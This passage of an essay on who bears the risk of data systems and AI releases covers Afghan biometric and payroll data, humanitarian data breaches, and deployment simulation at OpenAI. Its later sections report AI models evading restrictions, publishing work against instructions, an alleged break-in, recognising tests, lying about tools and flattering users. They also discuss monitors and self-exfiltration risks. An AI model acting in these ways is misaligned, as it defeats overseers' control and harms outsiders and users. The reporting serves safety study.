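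The strongest testimony came from a former military commander whom the Taliban detained for 12 days in November 2021. They took his fingerprints and scanned his irises with a device he recognised from his training as a HIIDE. He said they told him they were checking whether he had been in the military and would kill him if they confirmed it. They found no match and let him go.

Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* notes that this failed search could mean something had prevented misuse of the data. A rough calculation supports that reading. Suppose there was an even chance beforehand that his captors could search the army's full records. If they could, they might still have missed him 10% of the time, because of a bad scan or a missing record. If they had only the profiles on one scanner, they would have missed him perhaps 99% of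 the time. The failed search then lowers the chance that they had full access from 50% to about 9%. This estimate covers one group of fighters in one month, and others may have had better access or gained it later.

Other accounts suggest successful searches, but less directly. Judges showed Human Rights Watch a post from a Telegram group about a colleague in Bamiyan whom the Taliban had arrested at a passport office. Members of the group said his fingerprints had helped identify him. Another judge said fighters had looked for her at her mother's home, an address she believed only the Supreme Court's system contained. A Taliban brigade commander reportedly boasted in August 2021 that his unit was using American scanners to search the interior ministry's records. Journalists had reported in 2016 and 2017 that Taliban fighters were scanning bus passengers and executing those they identified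 as members of the security forces.

The evidence shows that the Taliban hold scanners and at least some state databases, and have tried to use them to search for people. It doesn't show how many people they found that way. They also had lists of names and photographs at checkpoints, employment records, social media and informants. Human Rights Watch documented 47 killings or forced disappearances of former security force members in the first 11 weeks of Taliban rule, but nobody can sort those cases by how the perpetrators found their victims.

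### Whether the Taliban have the pay database

The pay database, APPS, would be especially useful to the Taliban. Each profile had at least 40 fields, including the person's relatives, home village and two people who had vouched for them when they joined. A UN development official told Human Rights Watch that "since the Taliban is now the government, they have unfettered access". But a former government adviser said staff had lost access a week before Kabul fell. Technical staff at the ministries and the contractor had told him they believed the US government had taken the servers out of the country.

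Three years later, Paul Rimmer, a former deputy chief of British defence intelligence, reached the opposite conclusion. He wrote in *The Independent Policy Review* (Rimmer, 2025) that the biometric details held by the former government were "all believed to have transferred" to the Taliban. He had access to intelligence officials, so his view deserves some weight. But his source on APPS is an August 2021 MIT Technology Review article that predates the adviser's account, and the published version of his review does not address that account, so it is still unclear whether the Taliban obtained the data.

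### Afghans exposed by a British spreadsheet

Rimmer was reviewing a different loss of data. In February 2022 an official at Britain's Ministry of Defence sent a spreadsheet to someone outside government who was helping check Afghans' applications for relocation. The file appeared to list about 150 applicants, but it also contained hidden details from more than 18,500 other applications, according to AfghanEvac's *The UK Afghan data breach report* (2026), which summarises a parliamentary inquiry. The ministry noticed the breach only in August 2023, when someone posted part of the data on Facebook.

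The government then obtained a super-injunction, a court order that forbids people even to mention that it exists. The judge, Chamberlain, explains in *Ministry of Defence v Global Media and Entertainment Limited* (2025) that the secrecy was meant to stop the Taliban from looking for the file while Britain moved people out. He had tried to lift the order in May 2024, partly because it kept people who would not be relocated from protecting themselves, but the Court of Appeal overruled him. The government told the people affected in July 2025. Sara de Jong, who runs a charity for Afghan interpreters, told the House of Commons Defence Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2025) that people were angry to receive advice, such as hiding their social media profiles, that they had needed 22 months earlier.

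There is a serious dispute about whether the leak got anyone killed. Researchers surveyed 350 affected Afghans, of whom 231 said the ministry had contacted them directly. Of those 231, 49 said relatives or colleagues had died because of the leak, according to Arab News' *Dozens of Afghans say colleagues, relatives killed after UK data breach*. A caseworker who had raised the alarm compiled a list of 200 alleged victims and named a Taliban unit that was hunting them, according to *Persons formerly affiliated with foreign forces*, a guide from the EU's asylum agency.

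Rimmer found little evidence of a systematic campaign of revenge. He concluded that the Taliban already had so much data that the spreadsheet was unlikely to change anyone's risk much. He told MPs in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that only the caseworker had described such a campaign to him and that he could not corroborate the details. The committee heard more evidence of targeting than he had, and said his review should not be the final word.

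The survey can't settle the dispute either. If one soldier from a unit of 100 dies, 99 colleagues can truthfully report a death, so 49 reports could represent far fewer victims. Relatives also usually can't know how the killers found the victim. But the killing of former soldiers has certainly continued. Military Times' *Despite Taliban amnesty declaration, killings of US allies persist* (2025) identified 110 deaths since 2023.

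A better test would compare people who applied for relocation shortly before the spreadsheet was made with similar people who applied shortly after. Both groups would have had similar reasons to fear the Taliban, but only the first was in the file. If the leak led to killings, a higher share of the first group should have been killed. The ministry has both lists, though tracing people safely in Afghanistan would be difficult.

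Rimmer's review led the government to end its secret relocation scheme for people in the spreadsheet, partly on the grounds that the Taliban had already inherited so much data. The earlier loss of data thus became a reason to treat the spreadsheet leak as less serious. The leaks have continued. The legal information service EIN reports that the unit handling Afghan applications had suffered 49 breaches by August 2025, and Rahmati (2026), in *Personal Data of Afghan Allies to Britain Leaked for 50th Time*, reported another a year later.

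### Yemen: data as the price of access

In Yemen, the World Food Programme (WFP) wanted biometrics because food was not reaching the people it was meant for. In late 2018, the agency checked seven distribution centres in Sanaa, the Houthi-controlled capital, and found that about 60% of the recipients listed there had received nothing. It proposed registering recipients by fingerprint and iris so that officials could not collect rations in other people's names.

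The Houthi authorities said the WFP's control of the data violated Yemeni law, and accused the agency of working for foreign intelligence. They had an obvious interest in avoiding the check. But the WFP had just announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data company whose customers included intelligence agencies. Although the WFP said Palantir would not have access to recipients' personal data, a Yemeni who feared the United States more than the Houthis had some reason to worry about the agency's database.

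In June 2019 the WFP suspended general food aid to 850,000 people in Sanaa but continued to feed malnourished children and pregnant and nursing women. The two sides reached an agreement in August, and distribution resumed. Registration was slow after that, and in December 2023 the agency again paused general food distribution in Houthi areas because of a funding shortage and a disagreement over who should receive the reduced aid.

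The WFP kept control of its data in 2019, but the people who went without rations for two months had no part in the negotiations. They missed those rations because the agency was protecting them from aid diversion and perhaps from surveillance. An agency may also lose control of data it formally holds. Houthi forces raided a UN compound in Sanaa in October 2025 and reportedly took phones, computers and servers. It isn't publicly known whether any of the devices held recipients' data.

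### The Red Cross breach of 2022

The ICRC's biometrics policy shows that it had thought carefully about such dangers, but it still lost control of other sensitive data. In January 2022 it announced that hackers had broken into servers holding information on more than 515,000 people. At least 60 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies had collected the information to trace missing people and reunite families. The records included names, locations and contact details, some of them for detainees and people fleeing conflict.

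The intruders had entered in November 2021 through a security flaw that the ICRC had not yet patched, and went undetected for about 70 days. They used code written specifically for the ICRC's servers, which suggests a deliberate and capable attacker. The ICRC did not name a culprit. By mid-February it had received no ransom demand and had seen no evidence that anyone had published or traded the data.

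The ICRC took the system offline, which slowed the search for missing relatives, and announced the breach the day after confirming it. It then began contacting people by phone and letter, and sent teams to some remote communities. These people could at least take precautions while the danger was new, unlike the Afghans in the British spreadsheet. But the ICRC had to hold their data itself rather than put it on cards, because tracing works by comparing what a missing person's family knows with records from elsewhere.

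### Designs that limit the damage

An agency can reduce what a hostile government would gain, but each method has a cost.

| Design | What a hostile government could still learn | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Collect less | Only what the service needs, without tribe or profession, for example | Less evidence for settling disputes about who someone is |
| Keep the template only on a card | Whatever is on a card it finds on someone | No search for people who register twice |
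| Store codes without names | Whether a person it has already caught is in the database | People can't contest a false match |
| Delete on a set date | Only the most recent records | People can claim again after the date, and lose proof of past service |
| Plan for withdrawal | Little, if staff act in time | Pay and aid that depend on the data stop |

If UNHCR had used cards instead of the iris search on the Afghan border, few known cases of fraud would have got through, because the search refused so few people. In Yemen, a card could have shown whether the person collecting a ration was the one on the list, but it could not have stopped an official from enrolling the same accomplice under ten names. A card can also incriminate its holder. In August 2021, Afghans who had helped the Americans feared that papers proving it would get them killed. They could burn the papers, but they might need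 them later to get a visa.

How much removing names protects people depends on what the database is for. An iris code in UNHCR's database shows only that someone once went home with the agency's help. A code in a database of people who worked for the US military could get someone killed even without a name attached. The commander's captors already had him, so they needed only a match. Without names, a government couldn't print a list of people to hunt, but it could still check everyone at a roadblock.

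Deletion dates would have greatly reduced the size of UNHCR's database, which grew to more than four million images over about 19 years, an average of about 210,000 a year. If UNHCR had deleted each image after a year, it would typically have held only about 210,000 at a time. But someone could then have claimed travel money again after a year. Jacobsen and Steinacker argue that the whole database would become useless if the Afghans who had returned fled again, because the new refugees could well be people already in it. They called on UNHCR to prepare to destroy it.

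Destroying records can also harm the people in them. Britain wrongly refused relocation to many former members of two Afghan special units, known as the Triples, that had worked with its special forces. It later overturned 884 refusals after a review that included payment records officials had not considered before. AfghanEvac also explains that the ministry sent out its disastrous spreadsheet partly because it had lost access to Afghan employment records and needed outside help to check applicants' claims. Moving such records to a safe country may therefore protect people better than deleting them, if that country can keep the records secret.

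If the adviser's account of APPS is right, the Americans did something like this a week before Kabul fell. It is easier when the servers, or the keys that decrypt them, are already abroad. Timing is the hard part, because cutting off a government's payroll too early could hasten its collapse, so a plan needs to specify in advance who can give the order and what would trigger it. According to MIT Technology Review, APPS had no policy for deleting or keeping data, even in the event of a Taliban takeover.

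### Conversations on a company's servers

The conversations that AI developers store can reach governments by all four routes, though governments have so far made limited use of them. OpenAI said it received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024 and disclosed information about 132 accounts. It had about 300 million weekly users at the end of that year, so this was fewer than one account for every two million users. The first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data became public in October 2025. American investigators were looking for the administrator of a child abuse website, a purpose few people would object to.

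The data has also leaked. In March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had left a database open on the internet without a password, exposing more than a million log entries, including users' chats. DeepSeek stores its users' data in China, where the law requires companies to assist state intelligence work. A Chinese dissident who confided in its chatbot would therefore have more to fear from DeepSeek lawfully sharing the chats with the government than from hackers.

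For most users, the Afghan comparison overstates the danger. A chatbot conversation isn't linked to an iris scan, and a user can give a false name, delete the conversation or switch to another company. Most governments that users fear also can't physically reach an American developer's servers. None of the incidents above resembles the capture of a national identity system, and a government looking for former soldiers would learn much more from a payroll than from chatbot conversations.

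But conversations reveal things that no payroll contains. A gay man in a country that punishes homosexuality may tell a chatbot what he has told nobody else. If he writes from his own phone and pays with his own card, a false name won't hide him for long. His government could demand the records, perhaps by threatening to block the service or arrest the company's local staff. It could also use AI to search the text for opinions and plans, which would cost far less than paying officers to read it. A user's own government may also change, so someone who trusts it today can't know who will be able to demand the same conversations in ten years.

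Deletion is the most useful of the aid designs here, because a company can't hand over what it no longer has. If it keeps conversations for 30 days instead of three years, a demand or a breach exposes about a thirty-sixth as much of a steady user's history. But deletion also limits what the company can learn. The delusions that Moore and colleagues studied developed over long conversations, and a company that deletes everything after a month may never see how they began. It could ask some users for permission to keep more, but those with the most to fear from their government would be wise to refuse, so the company would learn least about them.

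## Ways to learn with fewer people exposed

A company that has kept its users' conversations can learn from them again without showing anyone a new model. OpenAI has developed a method for this called deployment simulation. Its results bear directly on the case for iterative deployment, which depends on the claim that no narrower method would teach a developer as much as wide release. Developers can also let their own staff use a model first, invite volunteers, admit only users they trust, or wait. These all expose fewer people at first, but some leave out the people most likely to be harmed.

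### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out five steps. (Williams also led the 2024 experiment in which a model learned to manipulate gullible simulated users.)

1. The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations with its current model and cuts each one off just after a message from the user.
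2. It removes the old model's reply to that message, and the unreleased model writes a new one.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Another AI model grades every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies becomes the forecast, so 20 bad replies in 200,000 would give a forecast of 10 per 100,000.
5. If the company releases the model, it grades a sample of real replies in the same way and compares the result with the forecast.

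The person who wrote the original message never sees the new reply, so a dangerous answer reaches nobody. The sample also reflects what people really ask, which testers have to guess.

Replaying also makes models less likely to recognise a test and behave differently. Williams and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from tests or from real use. It classed about 99% or more of the records from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of the real ones. The model's written reasoning mentioned how it was being supervised or graded in more than 60% of cases in tests designed to provoke misconduct, compared with 0.12% in real use.

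### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four successive models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, of which eleven concerned harmful content, such as help with violence or encouragement of emotional dependence, and nine concerned dishonesty and similar faults, such as lying about what a tool had returned. It reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or about 7.

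The researchers also compared the method with OpenAI's older tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These tests cover only some of the harmful content. Over three releases, the real rate of such content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the older tests did so in 7 (54%).

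That comparison slightly understates how well the older tests did. In three of the 13 cases, all about extremism, no model failed the older tests before or after the change, so they gave no prediction, which the researchers counted as wrong. In the other 10 cases, the older tests were right 7 times and the simulation 9 times. Still, a test that no model fails is little use for detecting an increase, and extremist content became more than five times as common with GPT-5.4.

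The simulation did less well when compared with the much cruder method of assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, it beat this method on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. Some of the individual results are below, in bad replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
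| Lying about its tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Pretending to search the web while doing a sum | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows why the method is useful despite its average score. Lies about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly, whereas assuming no change can never give a warning. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than the no-change assumption for 8. But a developer learns which rates have changed only after release, so it can't know in advance when to trust the simulation over that assumption.

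The last row shows the largest error, an underestimate by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated set-up and the real service. When they removed the effect of those differences, the largest error was a factor of about 2.5. They say they have since fixed the suspected main cause, so later forecasts may be better. They also found that the audit would have caught the behaviour in the last row before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it.

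The two rows about emotional reliance and delusions are more worrying because they are the closest to the failures that hurt ChatGPT users in 2025. In both cases the simulation predicted a small fall, but the rate rose. The rate of encouraging emotional reliance was three times the forecast. The forecast may have been too low because dependence builds up over many messages, while in a simulation the new model writes only the last reply in a conversation that the old model shaped. However, the researchers report that simulating several replies did not noticeably improve their forecasts in early experiments.

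OpenAI registered its first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 before the release. After the release, it improved the simulation and registered a second set in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The forecasts in the table come from the second set. The first set beat neither the older tests nor the assumption of no change by a statistically convincing margin. OpenAI has therefore shown that the method can work, but its record of forecasts made before a release is still short and unimpressive.

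Replaying conversations would probably have caught the flattering update of April 2025 if someone had thought to grade for flattery. The fault was so common that a few thousand replayed conversations should have revealed it. But flattery isn't among the 20 behaviours OpenAI tracked a year later, so the company would have depended on the audit for unexpected faults, and so far there has been only one new fault for that audit to find.

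### Failures too rare to appear

OpenAI says its simulation experiments could not be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. More than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week in February 2026. If they each sent an average of 20 messages a week, they would send about 2.6 billion a day, and a failure slightly rarer than that limit could happen nearly 13,000 times a day without the experiments measuring it.

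A larger sample would lower the limit. OpenAI gives the example of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a run of a million would have about a 10% chance of including. By the 3/*p* rule, a 95% chance would take 30 million conversations. Releasing a model to find such a failure would expose users to it across all of those conversations, whereas simulating them would mostly take computing time. If the grader wrongly flagged 1 reply in 100,000, then 30 million replies would produce about 300 false alarms along with about three real cases. A few people could read all the flagged replies in a day or two.

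Williams and colleagues suggest that it is more efficient to choose conversations that are more likely to go wrong and then correct for that choice. Suppose 0.07% of conversations involve someone showing signs of psychosis or mania, and a new model answers one in ten of them badly. A random sample of 20,000 conversations would contain about 14 with such signs and only one or two bad replies to them. If the developer instead took 10,000 conversations with those signs and 10,000 without, it would see about 1,000 bad replies in the first group. It could then multiply the 10% failure rate by the group's 0.07% share to estimate that such replies would occur in 7 per 100,000 conversations overall.

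The developer would then know a lot about how the model treats people in distress, but the ordinary half of the sample would still be too small to reveal rare failures elsewhere. Old conversations also cannot reveal failures that depend on something that was not possible when they took place, such as the model using a new tool. Williams and colleagues warn that their results come from a series of similar models and are not evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do.

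### Whose conversations make this possible

The replayed conversations came from ChatGPT users whose settings allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, though many may never have looked at that setting. The researchers excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the coding tool Codex, employees' chats, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats, which aren't kept in a user's history. Business customers and people who opted out will also get the safer model, even though the conversations used to make it safer come from consumers who didn't opt out.

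OpenAI could simulate the release of GPT-5.1 only because people had already used GPT-5, which had answered some of them badly. The company also had to release each model to learn whether its forecast was right. A developer with no users has no past conversations to replay, so the first people to use a new kind of system still bear the risk from faults that haven't been found.

Testing a new model on past conversations should reduce the risk to later users. The people who wrote those conversations lose some privacy, but they are not exposed to the new model. OpenAI says it automatically removed identifying information before its tests and reported only totals.

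Deployment simulation may not require keeping conversations for years, which would increase the danger from hackers and governments. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a broad period but concluded that the most recent ones might have given better forecasts. Their GPT-5.4 data covered only two weeks. A company that deleted conversations after a month could therefore still use the method.

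### What outsiders can test

If only the developer has the conversations, everyone else has to trust its figures. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests the same method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors got free access to ChatGPT's models and explicitly agreed to have their chats published with identifying details removed. This is much closer to informed consent than a setting that is on by default.

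Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models. On average, the estimates were wrong by a factor of about three, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. This is accurate enough to tell a common fault from a rare one, but not to detect a modest change between releases. Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better on a given behaviour, and were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

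With the public data, errors were about 37 times larger for faults that involve tools or longer tasks than for the rest. This isn't surprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two messages from the user. Outsiders also can't normally read a model's private reasoning, which often shows whether a false statement was a lie or a mistake, but working without it only raised the average error on the dishonesty behaviours from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

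Researchers can also use the same conversations to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 of them with 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to count the objectionable replies. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents conversations to provoke serious misconduct, and their ranking was almost identical in both tests. GPT-5.4 may have favoured OpenAI's models, as the researchers admit, but anyone could repeat the exercise with a different judge. A regulator could also ask a company to replay recent conversations on its own servers and publish the totals, which would give outsiders better evidence without showing them anyone's chats.

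### When staff use the model first

Internal deployment means that a developer's own staff use a model before the public does, or instead of the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one case in detail. The company had built a model that could work unsupervised for very long periods and let some staff use it under monitoring. The model repeatedly tried to get around restrictions that had made earlier models stop and return to the user. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this, partly because they were designed for shorter tasks. The company's controls also checked actions one at a time, so a series of steps that each looked acceptable could add up to something no one would have approved.

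OpenAI paused access and made four main changes:

- It turned the incidents into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks.
- It built a monitor that follows the whole course of a task and can pause it.
- It gave staff a better view of what the model was doing.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the tasks that had gone wrong, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The company restored limited access and reported in July 2026 that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

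Here iterative deployment worked as its defenders describe, but with a small group of employees in place of the public. This also suggests that finding some kinds of failure doesn't require many people. The company needed many long tasks, and a few people can start thousands of them. For another study, Williams and colleagues had about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff using coding agents. By the 3/*p* rule, that many tasks would give a 95% chance of revealing a failure that happens once in 40,000 tasks.

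They used those records to simulate a new coding model before staff had access to it. Running an unreleased agent on real systems could cause the damage they were trying to predict, so another AI model imitated the responses of the files, programs and websites. When that model had enough information about the original task, a third model could hardly tell the simulated results from real ones. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. This method may reveal some faults before even employees encounter them.

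Employees are also better placed than most users to accept the risk. They know the model is new, they are paid, and they can report a problem to the people who built it. They may still feel unable to refuse a tool their employer wants them to try, but they are in much less danger than a vulnerable user such as a lonely teenager.

### Why keeping a model inside does not contain the risk

One of the failures during OpenAI's internal tests affected people outside the company. The model was told to share results only within the company, but it published some of its work in a public competition to train a small language model quickly. OpenAI soon withdrew the entry, but other competitors had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The idea was good, so these competitors probably benefited. But nobody had asked them whether they wanted an unreleased model in their contest,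 and another entry from it might not have been useful.

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an unreleased model was also responsible for the far more serious break-in at Hugging Face. Any model that can reach the internet exposes outsiders to risk, whether or not they can use it.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) made this argument a year and a half earlier. A capable agent inside a company could sabotage research or copy itself to computers the company doesn't control, and testing it just before public release would be too late to prevent this. If the company also keeps the model secret, it puts the public at risk without their knowledge or consent. METR compared this with research on dangerous pathogens, where strict security begins long before there is a product to release.

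Internal deployment is worse than public release in that failures are easier to keep secret. When a model is public, users can complain, journalists can investigate, and researchers can run their own tests. When only staff use it, the company decides whether anyone else hears about a failure. OpenAI published its July account, but it chose which incidents to describe.

According to Mills, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to stop releasing their most powerful future models and use them only internally. That would protect the public from misuse by customers, but the companies would get most of the benefit while outsiders still bore part of the risk. Some people favour a compromise that gives outsiders access only through particular products, such as those for science or mathematics. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and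 added that the company's responsibility starts in training.

### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

Anthropic has tried slowing down. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed laws that would require risk assessments, independent testing and limits on how quickly AI can improve itself. He also announced that Anthropic had begun to act on some of these ideas without waiting for a law. The company took three main steps that affect when anyone meets a new model:

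- It paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported.
- It delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main aims were to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment.
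- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models.

No incident prompted the training delay, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). One reader of the post asked how outsiders could tell a real sacrifice from an ordinary gap between training runs. They can't tell from the announcement alone, but Anthropic has also begun giving independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and those evaluators may be able to check.

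Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" for American companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei still thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable.

Critics find the measures far too small. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model of how AI might speed up its own development and found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) welcomed the direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years and an international agreement. The mathematician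 Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first call for a slowdown to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to about 50 km/h instead of stopping. After the second essay, he concluded in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the comparison had been too generous and that 85 km/h would have been more accurate.

These critics are asking whether the delays would prevent a catastrophe, but what the company does with the time matters more to the people exposed to an ordinary failure. Waiting alone reveals nothing, but in two weeks the company could replay a large number of conversations or run thousands of monitored tasks. The 14-day rule would slow development, but it restricts only research on making models more capable. Staff could use the new model for other work from the first day, and an unruly agent might still reach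 people outside the company.

Pausing general release keeps the public away from a new model, but people who would benefit have to wait, and Anthropic learns less about how the public would use it. That loss of information is smaller than it would have been a few years ago, because Anthropic already has millions of conversations with earlier models.

### Volunteers, trusted users and gradual release

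Some failures appear only in what happens to users, so replaying conversations cannot reveal them. A simulation can show whether a model agrees with a delusion, but not whether the person then stops sleeping or cuts off their family. The developer needs real users to find that out, though it can start with far fewer than 500 million.

Suppose a failure harms one user in 10,000, and the company releases the model to 1,000 people, then another 10,000, then another 100,000, watching for problems after each step. The chance that the failure harms at least one person in the newest group rises from about 10% to 63% and then to almost 100%. If the company didn't notice the failure until the end of the third step, it would have harmed about 11 people, compared with about 50,000 if the company had released the model to 500 million people at once. Even if the company noticed only one case in ten, it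 would almost certainly discover the failure by the end of a fourth step of another million people, when about 111 people would have been harmed.

The main drawback of this approach is that it is slow. If a delusion takes six weeks to develop, each step has to last at least six weeks, and four steps would take nearly half a year. A company that considers one six-week delay a major sacrifice will be reluctant to do that for every update. It could reserve the slow schedule for changes to a model's personality or memory, which are most likely to affect vulnerable people, and release a bug fix in a day.

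The developer also has to choose who uses an update first. Opt-in testers, unlike the first users of the April 2025 update, know that they are using something unfinished. But people who volunteer to try new software are unlikely to resemble those most at risk. They may be more confident, more sceptical and quicker to find flattery ridiculous.

The WildChat results partly answer this. WildChat's contributors were also volunteers, and their conversations predicted how often most faults would occur among ordinary ChatGPT users to within a factor of about three. But Sheahan and Carroll had expected people who agreed to publish their chats to avoid sensitive subjects. Their study also measured the models' answers, not what happened to the people who read them. Volunteers are therefore a reasonable sample for finding common faults in a model's answers, but a poor one for identifying the people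 those faults harm.

Trusted users are even less typical, but companies choose them for that reason when a model has dangerous abilities. For example, a company might limit a model that can find security flaws to people who protect computer systems at hospitals or banks, so that criminals don't get it. Their use can show whether the model is useful and whether it exceeds its instructions, but not what a criminal would do with it. To learn that, the company has to hire experts to attack the model's safeguards or wait for real abuse after a wider release.

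The gap matters most for people in psychological distress, and a larger trial is an inefficient way to close it. If one in ten distressed users gets a harmful reply, a trial needs about 43,000 members of the public to find one case. It needs 86,000 if distressed people are half as common among volunteers, and only about 30 if the developer recruits people who have had a psychotic episode. Recruiting them would expose very few people, but it would concentrate the danger on those least able to bear it, which is the unfairness that research ethics is supposed to prevent.

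Replaying conversations from people in distress is the better place to start. Moore and colleagues did this with logs from 18 people who had already been harmed, and their test clearly separated better models from worse ones without exposing anyone to GPT-4o again. Only a model that passed such a test would be tried with a small group of people with a history of illness. They would have to agree to take part while they were well, and a clinician would follow each of them and could end the trial. The volunteers would still take a risk largely for other people's benefit, so the company should guarantee their care before the trial begins.

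## Who answers for the harm and who pays

A guarantee of care, made to volunteers before a trial begins, settles who will pay if they are harmed. Most AI deployments begin without such a guarantee. Someone should also take responsibility for the decision to expose people to risk, and someone should explain to them afterwards what went wrong. Paying, taking responsibility and explaining can fall to different organisations, or to nobody.

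OpenAI decided to release the April 2025 update that made its chatbot flatter users, and it explained the failure publicly within days, but in its explanations it offered nothing to users who had acted on the chatbot's bad advice. In Kenya, citizens who are refused an identity card get no explanation, so they can't tell whether to blame UNHCR or the government. In Bangladesh, it was hard to say who had made the decision, because UNHCR helped collect the data, the government sent it to Myanmar, and Myanmar chose what to do with it.

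It is usually clear who makes the decisions in an AI company, but less clear who could overrule them. Coggins and colleagues point out that under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the chief executive appoints the members of the safety advisory group and can make decisions without its participation.

### Why a refugee can't take the UN to court

The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations bars national courts from hearing a case against the UN unless the UN waives its immunity. UNHCR and the World Food Programme rely on this protection. The treaty also makes the UN's documents inviolable wherever they are, so no court can order staff to hand them over.

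Immunity protects refugees as well as officials. Without it, a judge in a hostile host state could order UNHCR to hand over its register of refugees. The Houthi authorities said the WFP's control of recipients' data broke Yemeni law, and a court they controlled would probably have agreed.

In return, the treaty requires the UN to provide another way to settle private claims, but victims have not been able to enforce this. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and nearly 10,000 people died. The UN refused to consider the victims' claims for compensation, and in 2016 an American appeals court upheld its immunity. Later that year the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, apologised and proposed a $400 million aid package, but donors provided only a small part of it.

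A refugee wrongly refused aid loses much less and is even less likely to find a lawyer. She can complain to the agency's staff. Under UNHCR's 2015 data protection policy, refugees can also ask UNHCR what data it holds on them, have mistakes corrected, request deletion and object to how it uses the data. But UNHCR itself decides on these requests. People can sometimes sue the host government instead, as the Kenyan petitioners in Garissa did with some success.

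Compensating someone wrongly refused a travel grant on the Afghan border would have been cheap, since the average grant was about $20. But UNHCR couldn't have paid everyone who said they had been wrongly refused, because repeat claimants would then have got a second grant. It would first have needed an appeal that could tell wrongful refusals from repeat claims, such as a scan of the other eye.

### Vendors and the agencies' own rules

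The UN's immunity doesn't automatically cover the companies that supply it, but they benefit from it in practice. A refugee who wanted to sue the supplier of a faulty scanner would need the matching threshold, the error logs and the contract, and the UN agency's copies are in files that courts can't force it to release. The UN's standard contract terms require a supplier to cover the UN's costs if a third party sues over the supplier's work, but this protects the UN's budget and doesn't compensate the refugee. A supplier can therefore test a product on people who have almost no practical way to hold the supplier to account.

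The agencies reply that they have their own rules and oversight. UNHCR adopted a data protection policy in 2015 and added a more general one in 2022, and the WFP published a guide for its staff in 2016. Both organisations' auditors have criticised them publicly. In 2017 the WFP's auditors found serious weaknesses in how it handled recipients' data.

Internal oversight can improve decisions and produce explanations, but it is less useful when an agency ignores its own rules. UNHCR shared data with Bangladesh without the full impact assessment its policy required, and no outside regulator could fine it or order it to compensate anyone. An independent claims panel that could award modest fixed sums would partly fill this gap, and UNHCR could create one without giving up its immunity in national courts.

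### Oxfam's moratorium

In 2015 the charity Oxfam adopted a voluntary moratorium on biometrics in its programmes because it thought the risks were too poorly understood. It then commissioned a study from The Engine Room, a non-profit that advises organisations on technology and data. In 2018 the researchers reported little published evidence that biometrics reduced fraud overall. Iris scans can catch people who collect rations twice, but not officials who steal food before it reaches the camp.

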